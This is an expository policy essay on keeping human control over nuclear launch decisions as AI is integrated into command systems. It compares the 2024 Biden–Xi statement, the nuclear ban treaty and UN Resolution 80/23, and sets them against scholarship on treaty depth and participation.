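# Narrow norms on AI use that major powers accept, and comprehensive bans that they reject

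## What separates a narrow norm from a comprehensive ban?

A norm in international politics is a shared expectation about what states in a given position ought to do, whether or not it is written into law. Governments and campaigners who want to restrain a dangerous technology can seek a narrow use norm, which rules out one specific use and leaves development and other uses free, or a comprehensive ban, which forbids developing, possessing and using a whole class of technology. Both approaches have a long record with nuclear weapons, and both now have supporters who want to apply them to artificial intelligence. Much of the disagreement concerns the major powers, the states with the greatest capability in the technology at issue. For AI these are above all the United States and China, and for nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons they also include Russia.

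Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed a narrow norm when they met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. The White House (2024) reported that both leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) has the same wording. Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The one-sentence commitment doesn't define human control or provide for inspection, and it leaves both countries free to keep and build nuclear weapons.

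The other document, the United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), fills ten pages. Often called the nuclear ban treaty or TPNW, it commits each member never to develop, test, produce, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons. Members also promise not to transfer or receive them, use or threaten to use them, help anyone else do any of this, or let another state station such weapons on their territory. A nuclear-armed state may join, but it must take its weapons out of operation at once, submit a plan within 60 days for eliminating its programme verifiably and irreversibly, and destroy the weapons by a deadline that the members set. The treaty allows no reservations, so a state cannot exempt itself from particular clauses when it joins. A member may withdraw on twelve months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests,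 but if it is at war when the notice runs out, it stays bound until it is no longer at war.

*Treaty overview*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), says that a UN conference adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to one, with one abstention, and that it entered into force on 22 January 2021, after the fiftieth ratification. By December 2026, 75 states were parties and another 26 had signed but not yet ratified. Together they make up just over half of the 197 states counted in the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026), and none of them has nuclear weapons. All nine states that have nuclear weapons, or are believed to, boycotted the treaty's first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026. According to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press report, the parties closed the conference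 by warning about AI in nuclear command and control, the systems by which leaders receive warning, decide and give orders about nuclear weapons. They also called on the nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. So the governments that had renounced nuclear weapons also asked, among much else, for something close to what Biden and Xi had affirmed two years earlier.

### Scope, firmness and membership

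The Lima sentence and the nuclear ban treaty differ in what they restrict, how firmly they restrict it, and who has joined. These three dimensions vary separately, so the scope of a rule doesn't determine whether it is a loose promise or a strict treaty, or whether its members are great powers or small states.

A rule can forbid a single use, every use, possession, or the development that comes before possession. Its scope also depends on how broadly its drafters define what it covers. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 is a comprehensive ban by any standard, because it forbids the use, development, production, stockpiling and transfer of its weapon. But the Arms Control Association's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* notes that it covers only antipersonnel mines. Mines designed to destroy tanks are not covered. Some rules fit neither category well. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban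 Treaty of 1996 forbids every nuclear test explosion, yet a state could ratify it and keep its whole arsenal.

How firm a state's promise is depends first on whether it is a political commitment or a treaty. A political commitment is a public promise that does not bind the state under international law. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, while a signature alone usually signals an intention to ratify. Firmness also depends on how easily members can leave a treaty and whether anyone checks that they comply. A state can also keep a political commitment even though no court would enforce it.

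The number of member states is not very informative on its own. The two states that support the Lima sentence both have nuclear weapons, while none of the 101 states that have signed or joined the nuclear ban treaty has any.

The table places six instruments on these dimensions. Two of them are still only proposals.

| Instrument | What it restricts | How firmly | Who has joined |
|---|---|---|---|
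| US–China statement (2024) | One use: handing the decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine | Political commitment | The United States and China |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water | Binding law | 125 states, including the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom; France and China never signed |
| Nuclear ban treaty (2017) | Development, possession and use of nuclear weapons | Binding law | 75 states, none with nuclear weapons |
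| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Development, possession and use of antipersonnel mines | Binding law | 165 states in early 2025, before a group of European withdrawals; the United States, Russia and China stayed out |
| Proposed treaty on autonomous weapons | Some autonomous weapons entirely, others in part | Undecided | Nobody yet; states have two years to draft an instrument |
| Proposed prohibition of superintelligence | Development | No agreed treaty text | Nobody yet |

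The Partial Test Ban Treaty is the clearest case of a rule that is both narrow and binding. Its members may still test underground if no radioactive debris crosses their borders, and they may build as many warheads as they like. Within its narrow scope, the treaty binds them like any other. The US Senate approved ratification by 80 votes to 19, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*. The original parties were the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, which were the only countries besides France that had tested a nuclear weapon by then. The treaty has no end date. It has 125 parties, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017).

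Major powers do join some comprehensive bans. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids developing, stockpiling and using chemical weapons, and the United States, Russia and China all joined it. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) lists the same three countries as the permanent members of the UN Security Council that stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty. Both treaties ban a whole class of weapon, so the breadth of a ban cannot by itself explain who joins.

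Non-binding texts can also have broad aims. In October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly adopted a Japanese-led resolution seeking the abolition of nuclear weapons. Jiji Press (2026) reported 150 votes in favour. China and Russia were among the seven states that voted against it, and the United States and France abstained, although the resolution creates no legal duty to disarm.

The proposed treaty on autonomous weapons, often described as a ban on "killer robots", is hard to classify. Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, wants states to prohibit those that behave unpredictably and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack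 of binding treaty* (2026) summarises this position, which falls between a narrow use norm and a comprehensive ban because it would leave some autonomous weapons legal.

Its legal form is also undecided. States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. At their review conference in November 2026, about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters' reporting. The compromise gives a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

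Superintelligence means AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A prohibition would apply at development, the earliest stage, and to a class of system that nobody has yet shown to exist. Depending on where the drafters set the threshold, it could cover almost no current AI or a good deal of it. As with mines, a rule can ban everything in a class even if the class is small.

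### What counts as lasting restraint

For comparing the two strategies, restraint lasts when states forgo something they could do and have reason to do, and still forgo it after governments or circumstances change. San Marino belongs to the nuclear ban treaty, but it was not going to build a bomb anyway, so the fact that it has none is not an achievement of the treaty. A government that drops a weapon because it works badly has not shown restraint either. Austria and Ireland do give something up by belonging to the treaty, because members cannot rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection, as 33 states now do by the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's count.

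The test of whether major powers accept a norm is whether the states that matter join it, change their behavior, and maintain the restraint through a change of government or a strong temptation to abandon it.

The states whose participation matters are those that have the technology or could soon get it, and those whose refusal would give the others a reason to go ahead. Because an unwritten norm can't be signed, a state joins it by accepting it in public and letting others judge its conduct by it.

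A norm's effect on behaviour is harder to establish, because it depends on what a state would have done anyway, and governments like to promise what they already intend to do. Whether a state joins a treaty also doesn't always match how it behaves. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force. Nine of the 44 ratifications it requires are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. Yet The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. These figures don't show how much of the decline the treaty caused and how much came from states no longer seeing a need to test. A programme cancelled, a stockpile destroyed or a military plan rewritten because of the rule would be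 stronger evidence.

It takes time, and sometimes a crisis, to find out whether a norm will last. In late 1958 the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons on the basis of public declarations. The pause lasted almost three years. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so on 1 September. The United States followed two weeks later.

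Treaties can fail this test too. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, with Finland and Poland due to follow in early 2026. All of them cited Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. New START, which limited US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) quotes the president of the General Assembly as saying that no binding limits on strategic arsenals remain, for the first time since 1972. The US government changed within ten weeks of the Lima statement, when Biden left office.

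### The case for each strategy

Supporters of narrow norms point out that only a state with a technology can refrain from using it, so they want a rule that such states will accept. Governments find it easier to give up one use that frightens all of them than a capability they rely on. This matters more for AI than for mines, because AI has many uses that no government wants to lose. Supporters favour precedents like the nuclear test ban. Negotiators had spent eight years trying to end nuclear tests, and had stuck mainly on how to verify a ban on underground ones. Once Moscow accepted a treaty that left those out, the three powers finished it in ten days. Supporters argue that a modest agreement does some good immediately, gives officials practice in dealing with each other, and gives later governments something to build on. They add that it can become law if the parties come to trust it.

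Supporters of comprehensive bans doubt that a rule written to suit the major powers will restrain them when it matters. A narrow norm leaves in place the weapons, the war plans and the temptation to use them, and it may make everything it does not forbid seem more acceptable. These supporters would rather set the full standard first and have more states join over time. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor argues that each non-nuclear state that joins the nuclear ban treaty increases political pressure for disarmament. It adds that the treaties on biological weapons and nuclear non-proliferation also took years to gain their present authority, though both had more members at the same age. Supporters of bans can also cite the test ban. Its preamble states the aim of ending all nuclear tests for all time, but when other members tried at a conference in January 1991 to extend it to underground explosions,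 the United States made clear that it would block the change.

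## What have nuclear powers agreed about AI and nuclear launch?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly endorsed keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. They are India, Pakistan and the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers, which are the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. The Arms Control Association collects their statements in *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, and finds "a broad but loose consensus". It is loose because some governments promise only that a human will decide whether to launch. Others also promise human control over the warnings and advice that reach a leader beforehand, and over the steps that carry out the leader's order.

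### From a US policy to a joint sentence

In January 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that the leading states each declare that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It also wanted the United States to hold talks with Russia and with China on how AI might affect stability in a crisis. The United Kingdom made such a declaration in June 2022. It promised to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons whatever AI it used in its strategic systems, and encouraged the other nuclear powers to do the same.

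Two months later the United States, the United Kingdom and France submitted a joint working paper to the 2022 NPT review conference, in which they committed to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. In October the Biden administration made nearly the same commitment in its Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out US nuclear policy. The administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to stop using nuclear weapons as well as decisions to start.

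The phrase "informing and executing" in that formula is important because it extends the three allies' promise of human involvement to the steps before and after the decision itself, at least for whatever actions they consider critical. Informing a decision includes detecting an attack and advising the president about it, and executing one includes passing the order on and carrying it out.

They then tried to persuade other nuclear powers to join them. On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, said that the United States would welcome the same pledge from China and Russia, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. Later that year, a summit on military AI in South Korea produced a non-binding document that included the allies' wording. According to a reporter who questioned Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, in Lima, the United States,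 the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan endorsed it, and China refused to.

Meanwhile the United States had tightened its own rules. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) describes a framework that the Biden administration released on 24 October 2024 for national security agencies' use of AI. Agencies can request waivers from the safeguards for many risky uses, but not for a short list of prohibited uses. One prohibited use is taking the human out of the loop in actions critical to informing or executing the president's nuclear decisions. Congress adopted a variant of this rule in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out such decisions.

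When Biden and Xi met on 16 November, the United States already had a stricter rule than the one they affirmed. Their joint sentence covers only human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", and leaves out informing and executing that decision. In the next sentence of the White House account, the two leaders stress the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", which does not rule out anything specific.

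### What the promise cost

In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), reporters asked Sullivan how imminent the threat was. He said he was not suggesting that anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI, and he saw no imminent risk of it. The longer-term danger he described was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field. "You need to start somewhere," he said, and he thought human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons was a straightforward place to begin.

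He was less forthcoming about why China had changed its position. He said that the two governments now had an agreement they had not had at Biden and Xi's previous meeting, a year earlier in Woodside, California, and told reporters they could fill in the gaps themselves. Asked whether the incoming Trump administration had given any assurance that it would honour the agreement, he said it obviously had not.

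If Sullivan was right, agreeing to the sentence required very little of either country. There are no reports that either cancelled a programme or changed a war plan because of it. Neither government seems to have had a reason at the time to let a machine decide on nuclear war, so neither gave up anything it wanted. The United States had a stricter domestic rule, so it conceded almost nothing. China conceded slightly more, because it publicly accepted, together with its main rival, a standard for how it runs its nuclear command, and others can now quote that standard back to it.

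Governments could later have more to lose by promising to keep humans in control of nuclear launch. A government that fears a first strike could kill its leaders or cut their communications has a motive to let a machine retaliate in their place, and that motive grows if warning times shrink or the machines become more reliable. The promise would then forbid something that generals might want. The argument for making it early is that no government yet has such a system to defend, but an early promise is also untested, because the governments making it have never had to choose between keeping it and what they believe to be their survival.

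### What a human decision leaves to machines

Mennesson and Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, set out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026) what nuclear command systems do. Their list runs from awareness of the situation through planning and decision-making to managing forces and executing commands. A simplified nuclear alert shows how little of this the Lima sentence covers:

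1. Satellites and radars pick up signals, and software classifies them as a missile attack with some degree of confidence.
2. Other software combines the warning with intelligence about the enemy's forces. It estimates what the missiles are aimed at and when they will land.
3. Planning software matches the available weapons to targets and ranks the possible responses.
4. The leader picks a response, or waits.
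5. Communications systems carry the order to the crews, and software may reassign weapons or update their targets.

The joint sentence applies only to the fourth step. Either state could automate the other four and still truthfully say that a human made the decision.

How much that matters depends on how independent the fourth step is of the first three. A president can't see the missiles directly, only a probability, a map and a menu of options. If software produced all three, it has already determined most of what the president knows. Mennesson and Harjani explain why the software could be wrong. Developers have little data to train such systems on and few benchmarks to test them against, so a model that performs well in simulations may perform poorly in a real crisis. An adversary could also tamper with the training data, for instance to make the system ignore a particular kind of threat,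 and the tampering might go unnoticed until a crisis. Officers under pressure may also trust a machine's recommendation too much because it looks more objective than a colleague's opinion.

The Lima sentence sets no minimum time for a human to decide. Mennesson and Harjani warn that fast output from AI can shorten the time for action and leave less room for deliberation and diplomacy. AI could also give leaders more time. If software does in one minute what took analysts five, the leader gains four minutes to think. But planners could shorten the schedule to match, or the other side could speed up its own forces, and the leader would lose that extra time.

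A better AI classifier in an early-warning system could catch a false alarm that tired operators would have passed on. A rule that kept AI out of every step might therefore make an accidental war more likely, which is one reason governments that accept human control over the launch decision hesitate to restrict AI further.

### Different meanings of human control

Since 2012, the US Department of Defense has distinguished between a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop". A weapon with a human in the loop cannot attack a specific target until an operator selects and authorises it. A system with a human on the loop can act without anyone's input, but its supervisor can stop it. If a system would launch automatically unless an officer cancelled within three minutes, the officer would only be on the loop under the American definition. Another government could still call this human control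 without contradicting the wording agreed in Lima. A leader might also order in advance that a machine should retaliate if it detected nuclear explosions on home soil, in which case a human would have made the decision, but perhaps years before the launch.

Official statements since then suggest that governments differ in emphasis. The American texts focus on a human taking part in each critical action. China said in a November 2025 white paper on arms control that people must take "the ultimate responsibility" and that human control over weapons serves to prevent unauthorised actions. That wording mainly concerns who answers for a launch and who may order one, and it doesn't settle whether a human has to act at the moment of launch. Russia told the UN that it considers human control an important constraint on weapons that use AI, but it opposed putting the phrase "meaningful human control"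 into international agreements because international law does not define it. The Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that the nuclear powers had no agreed definitions and were not actively discussing how to put the principle into practice or enforce it.

Even with a shared definition, one government could hardly check whether another was complying. A worldwide network of monitoring stations can detect the tremors from a nuclear test, but software leaves no such trace. Whether a system recommends a launch or orders one may depend on a few lines of code or a single setting, which its owner could change after inspectors left. Nuclear powers are also unlikely to admit inspectors. Their command systems are secret and isolated by design, as Mennesson and Harjani point out, and whatever an inspector learned about them would help an enemy disable them. Nor would inspection show whether an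 officer had studied a warning or just approved whatever appeared on the screen, because both leave the same record of human approval.

Outsiders have only indirect evidence, such as published doctrine, budgets, leaks and what officials say when questioned. Such evidence can embarrass a government that announces a fully automatic launch system, but it would probably not reveal a system built in secret.

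### The vote on Resolution 80/23

In 2025 Mexico tried to turn the separate promises into a demand by the UN General Assembly. It began consultations in July and presented a draft to the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, on 30 October. Mexico stressed that the draft had no budgetary implications and created no new process or mechanism, according to an automatic transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The committee approved the draft the next day by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions.

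The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. France, the United Kingdom, the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

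UN General Assembly Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has four operative paragraphs and, like other Assembly resolutions of this kind, is not legally binding. In the first paragraph, the Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, with or without AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. In the second, it urges nuclear-weapon states that have not done so to publish doctrines that affirm this principle and put it into practice. The doctrines should also state that AI-equipped command systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" to use nuclear weapons. States may then voluntarily inform other governments, as far as national security allows. In the third, the Assembly stresses the need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and in the fourth it puts the subject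 on the agenda of its 2026 session.

The preamble acknowledges commitments by some of the states that refused to support the text. It quotes the Lima sentence, urges other governments to make similar declarations, and notes the long-standing British and French commitment.

| Text | Who supports it | Human control before the decision | Human control over the decision | Human control after the decision |
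|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint working paper (August 2022) | United States, United Kingdom, France | Yes, in critical actions | Implied | Yes, in critical actions |
| Lima sentence (November 2024) | United States, China | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Resolution 80/23 (December 2025) | 118 states, none with nuclear weapons | Yes, over all command systems | Yes | Yes, over all command systems |

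### Why nuclear powers voted against a principle they profess

France explained the vote on behalf of itself, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its *Explanation of vote* (2025) makes the case against the resolution in a single sentence, saying that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. The next sentence restates the three countries' commitment to human control, using the wording from 2022.

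Russia's delegate said that it was counterproductive to separate AI in nuclear command from the wider subject of strategic stability, and that such talks belonged primarily among states with nuclear weapons. He also considered the resolution premature, arguing that governments had no shared definition of AI or of human control, so any declaration would be speculative and open to many interpretations. He urged other delegations to vote against it too.

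China took a middle position in the United Nations' *First Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2025). It found "commendable elements" in the draft, but said that some paragraphs overstated the risks of military AI and touched on sensitive matters such as nuclear command without adequately addressing the legitimate concerns of the nuclear-weapon states. It abstained on the draft as a whole and on two individual paragraphs. In the adopted text, one of these lists the technical weaknesses of AI, and the other returns the subject to the Assembly in 2026.

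India said in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) that humans would make any decision to use its nuclear weapons. It abstained on the resolution, arguing that states do not yet share an understanding of the main concepts, that AI might improve nuclear command, and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. According to Mennesson and Harjani, Pakistan argued that the resolution missed risks outside command systems and overlooked differences in how nuclear powers run those systems and disclose information about them.

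The Western explanation is hard to accept as it stands. Australia and Switzerland also thought the text should have said more about the opportunities of AI, but both voted in favour. Japan had the same concern about balance and abstained. If Australia, a US ally, could vote yes despite this objection, a missing paragraph on benefits is a weak reason for voting no. Mexico had also softened its draft during the consultations, and the final preamble does mention possible benefits of AI, though for verifying disarmament and reducing risk. Egypt complained afterwards that Mexico had given up much of its ambition and that the nuclear powers had still refused to support the text.

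The difference in scope is more substantial. China had accepted human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the resolution extends it to the entire command system. China could therefore abstain without contradicting what Xi had affirmed in Lima. The allies have less reason to object to this scope, since their own wording already covers informing and executing the decision. However, that wording leaves them some discretion because they decide which actions are "critical", a qualifier the resolution doesn't include.

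The forum seems to have mattered as well. Russia said outright that it did, and China's abstention on the paragraph that schedules another debate also suggests this. If the reporter in Lima was right, so does China's earlier conduct, since within a few months in 2024 it turned down a document with many signatories and accepted a sentence with one partner. But the document had the wider formula and the sentence the narrow one, so either the forum or the scope could explain the difference.

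The nuclear powers can't have objected only to the Assembly as a forum. Washington and Beijing had earlier co-sponsored each other's AI resolutions there. On the same day in December 2025, the Assembly also voted on a broader text about military AI, and France, the United Kingdom and China were not among the ten states that opposed it or abstained. They were willing to let the Assembly discuss AI in war, but not to support an Assembly resolution about their nuclear command systems.

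The remaining explanation is that the nuclear powers fear other states will start to write the rules. Mennesson and Harjani read the votes this way, arguing that even a non-binding resolution can create expectations and that the nuclear powers wanted to guard against that. The United States came close to saying so about the broader text, after supporting an earlier version in 2024. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the American delegation warned of a "global governance regime" that would put a critical technology under centralised control. Klare connects this with President Trump's aim of American dominance in AI. But France and the United Kingdom voted against the nuclear text without opposing the broader one, so American hostility to AI governance explains at most one of the three votes.

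Elsewhere in the joint explanation, the three governments give a better clue to what they share. They reject any argument that the nuclear ban treaty contributes to customary international law, the unwritten law that can come to bind states through general practice. They made that point about other resolutions, and Mexico's text does not mention the ban treaty. Still, it shows that they watch for signs that a text they never accepted is being treated as binding on them. A demand by 118 states that they control their command systems in a particular way could look like a first step in that direction.

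Diplomats rarely give their full reasons, so the explanations of vote can't settle why states voted as they did. But the evidence best fits the view that nuclear powers will make this promise only in their own words. The resolution's wider scope was probably a separate reason for China.

### The promises of 2026

Several nuclear powers later did part of what the Assembly had urged. In its May 2026 national report for the NPT Review Conference, the Trump administration promised to keep a human "in the loop", "in all cases", for informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. France referred to the 2022 commitment in its own report. Russia, which had told the First Committee that human control had no agreed meaning, now reported that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, under strict oversight by its highest military and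 political leaders. India's foreign secretary had repeated in February that decisions on nuclear weapons would remain under human control.

The resolution probably doesn't deserve credit for these statements, because the American and French ones repeat a policy from 2022 and all three reports were written for the NPT conference. The passages quoted here also omit the harder half of what the Assembly requested, which was an explanation of how a government puts the principle into operation. They don't specify which warning systems use AI or how long a human has to review a warning.

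The American report is relevant to whether the norm can last. Sullivan had no assurance that Trump would keep to it, and Trump's administration has reversed much of Biden's policy on AI. But the administration kept the requirement for a human in the loop, in the broader version that includes informing and executing. The norm has not been tested in a crisis, but it has survived one change of government in the United States, although the policy that survived is a national one that predates the Lima sentence and was never conditional on China.

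States with and without nuclear weapons remain divided. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, calls the resolution a cautious move toward reducing risk, limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and this divide.

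## Why do powerful states accept modest commitments and refuse demanding ones?

Biden and Xi affirmed a statement that required almost nothing of them, while every nuclear power has refused to join a treaty that would require it to give up its arsenal. Political scientists see a similar pattern in agreements on trade, pollution and arms, and many explain it as a trade-off between depth and participation. Depth is how much an agreement requires beyond what its members would do anyway, and participation is how many of the states that matter join it. If more demanding agreements attract fewer members, campaigners have to choose between a strong rule and one that the major powers will join.

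### What a good compliance record can hide

The argument grew out of a dispute about why states keep their treaties. In the early 1990s several scholars, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, found that states generally complied with treaties and that punishment had little to do with it. They blamed most violations on unclear wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and thought governments could solve these problems through consultation, technical help and greater openness. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the finding but thought it showed much less than it appeared to.

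States choose which treaties to join, so a low rate of violations may only mean that they attempted nothing difficult. "Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" uses the example of a school board member who wants to cut spending on music. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. She hears equally few mistakes in both and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

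Downs and his co-authors expect states to avoid demanding treaties because the temptation to cheat grows as a treaty requires more. They model two countries with tariffs of 100 percent. Both would gain from cutting tariffs together, but each would gain more if it cheated while the other kept its word. In their numerical example, a threat to suspend the deal for two rounds is enough to sustain a tariff cut of 5 percent, but even a threat to end cooperation for good can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. States that are unwilling or unable to punish each other for cheating therefore have to settle for agreements that demand little.

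Cold War arms control gives some support to the view that powerful states accept commitments that demand little of them. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles. The United States was building none at the time, and the Soviet Union could finish the ones it had started. The second agreement, SALT II, reduced launchers and bombers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Full compliance with either agreement would have required little restraint.

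The START treaty is harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. It cut strategic delivery vehicles by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent, without provisions for enforcement. They reply that the Soviet system which had built those weapons no longer existed, so the treaty may have changed less than it appears to have. They may be right, but this reply makes their theory difficult to refute, because a defender can dismiss any deep agreement that states keep without punishment by claiming that they would have done much the same without it. Downs and colleagues write "We do not know" when they ask whether states must sometimes choose between solving a problem aggressively and including many members.

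### One standard or several

Part of the case for the trade-off rests on a simple voting model. Eleven states are ranked from most to least willing to cut pollution, and those that join vote on a single limit. If all eleven join, they adopt the limit the sixth state prefers. If only the five most willing join, they adopt the stricter limit the third state prefers. Adding reluctant states therefore weakens the limit for every member.

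Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, shows that this result depends on holding all members to the same limit. In his model, states bargain over a separate limit for each member. In one example, four states would each emit one unit of pollution without a treaty and a fifth would emit two, for a total of six. A treaty among all five cuts the total to about 2.2. If the treaty excludes the heaviest polluter, the total is about 3.5, and the other four also pollute more than they would if it had joined. When it joins, they benefit from its cuts, so they are willing to make larger cuts in return.

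The heaviest polluter cuts its emissions by about a third, the state that proposes the treaty by about half, and each of the others by almost 90 percent. The heaviest polluter does relatively well without an agreement, so it will join only on easy terms. The proposer benefits because it can offer the others just enough to make them accept. This pattern fits the conduct of the nuclear powers, which have more to lose than other states from a common rule and have preferred promises they word themselves.

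A comprehensive ban can't use Gilligan's solution, because it holds every state to a single standard of zero. The nuclear ban treaty gives nuclear-armed states time to disarm, but their final obligations are the same as everyone else's. Thompson and Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* describes a similar problem with multilateral agreements, which offer the same terms to states with very different costs. Bilateral agreements can suit each pair of states but take more negotiating. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is multilateral but holds its members to two standards, since it recognises five nuclear powers and requires the other members to forgo nuclear weapons. It has attracted many more members than the ban treaty. It has also left the largest arsenals with the states that had them first, which is one of the main complaints of the ban's supporters.

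Gilligan acknowledges an important limit to his model. If any invited state rejects the treaty, there is no treaty in that round, so no state can stay out while the others cut pollution. The heaviest polluter in his model would be better off outside a treaty among the other four. In reality, major powers can refuse to join a ban and still benefit from the restraint of the countries that join.

### What states have ratified

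Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested whether more demanding treaties attract fewer members, using 211 global environmental treaties. They compared each treaty's design with the number of ratifications it had received by 2006, allowing for how long it had been open. Treaties with specific numerical targets attracted 30 percent fewer ratifications. Provisions for monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect. Procedures for settling disputes were associated with 29 percent more ratifications, and assistance for developing countries with more than seven times as many. So only some demanding features seem to deter states, and a treaty can offer benefits that offset them.

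They also explain why the finding on enforcement may be too hopeful. The enforcement provisions in many environmental treaties may be so weak that no government fears them, and the hardest problems may never reach a treaty. The second possibility matters a great deal for AI and autonomous weapons, where much of the major powers' refusal came before any treaty text existed.

Spilker and Koubi (2016) later reached a less optimistic conclusion using much of the same data. Their paper, *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*, covers 220 environmental treaties from 1950 to 2000. They called a treaty "hard" if it had at least two of three features: numerical targets, monitoring or enforcement, and dispute settlement. The odds that a country would ratify a hard treaty were almost 24 percent lower than for other treaties. Because the definition of "hard" combines three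 features, the result can't show which of them deters states, and numerical targets could account for much of the effect.

Spilker and Koubi also found that countries were less likely to ratify when their constitutions required more than a simple majority in the legislature. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, but a president can make a political commitment like the Lima sentence without any vote. A president may choose a modest commitment partly because the Senate would reject a treaty.

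Neither study settles what major powers would do about weapons or AI. Both give a ratification by San Marino the same weight as one by the United States, although Bernauer and his co-authors found broadly similar effects when they looked separately at richer and more populous countries. Spilker and Koubi expect their result to apply less where states can retaliate in kind. States can often do so in arms control, because a state that catches its rival building forbidden weapons can build its own.

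### A worked example

A small calculation helps to show what the two strategies depend on. All its numbers are illustrative. Let each state's capability share be its fraction of the world's capability in some technology. Depth runs from 0, for a rule that changes nothing, to 1, for a rule that makes a state give up the technology entirely. Compliance runs from 0 to 1 as well. Then:

restraint = the sum over all states of (capability share × depth × compliance)

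Suppose states with 5 percent of the capability join a full ban and comply completely. The ban's effect is 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.05. Now suppose states with 90 percent of the capability join a narrow norm that requires a tenth as much, and they also comply completely. The norm's effect is 0.90 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09, nearly twice as large.

This assumes that the ban has no effect on states that stay out. Suppose instead that it makes them hold back by a fraction q of what it requires of members. The other 95 percent of capability then adds 0.95 × q, and the ban overtakes the norm when:

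0.05 + 0.95q > 0.09, or q > 0.042

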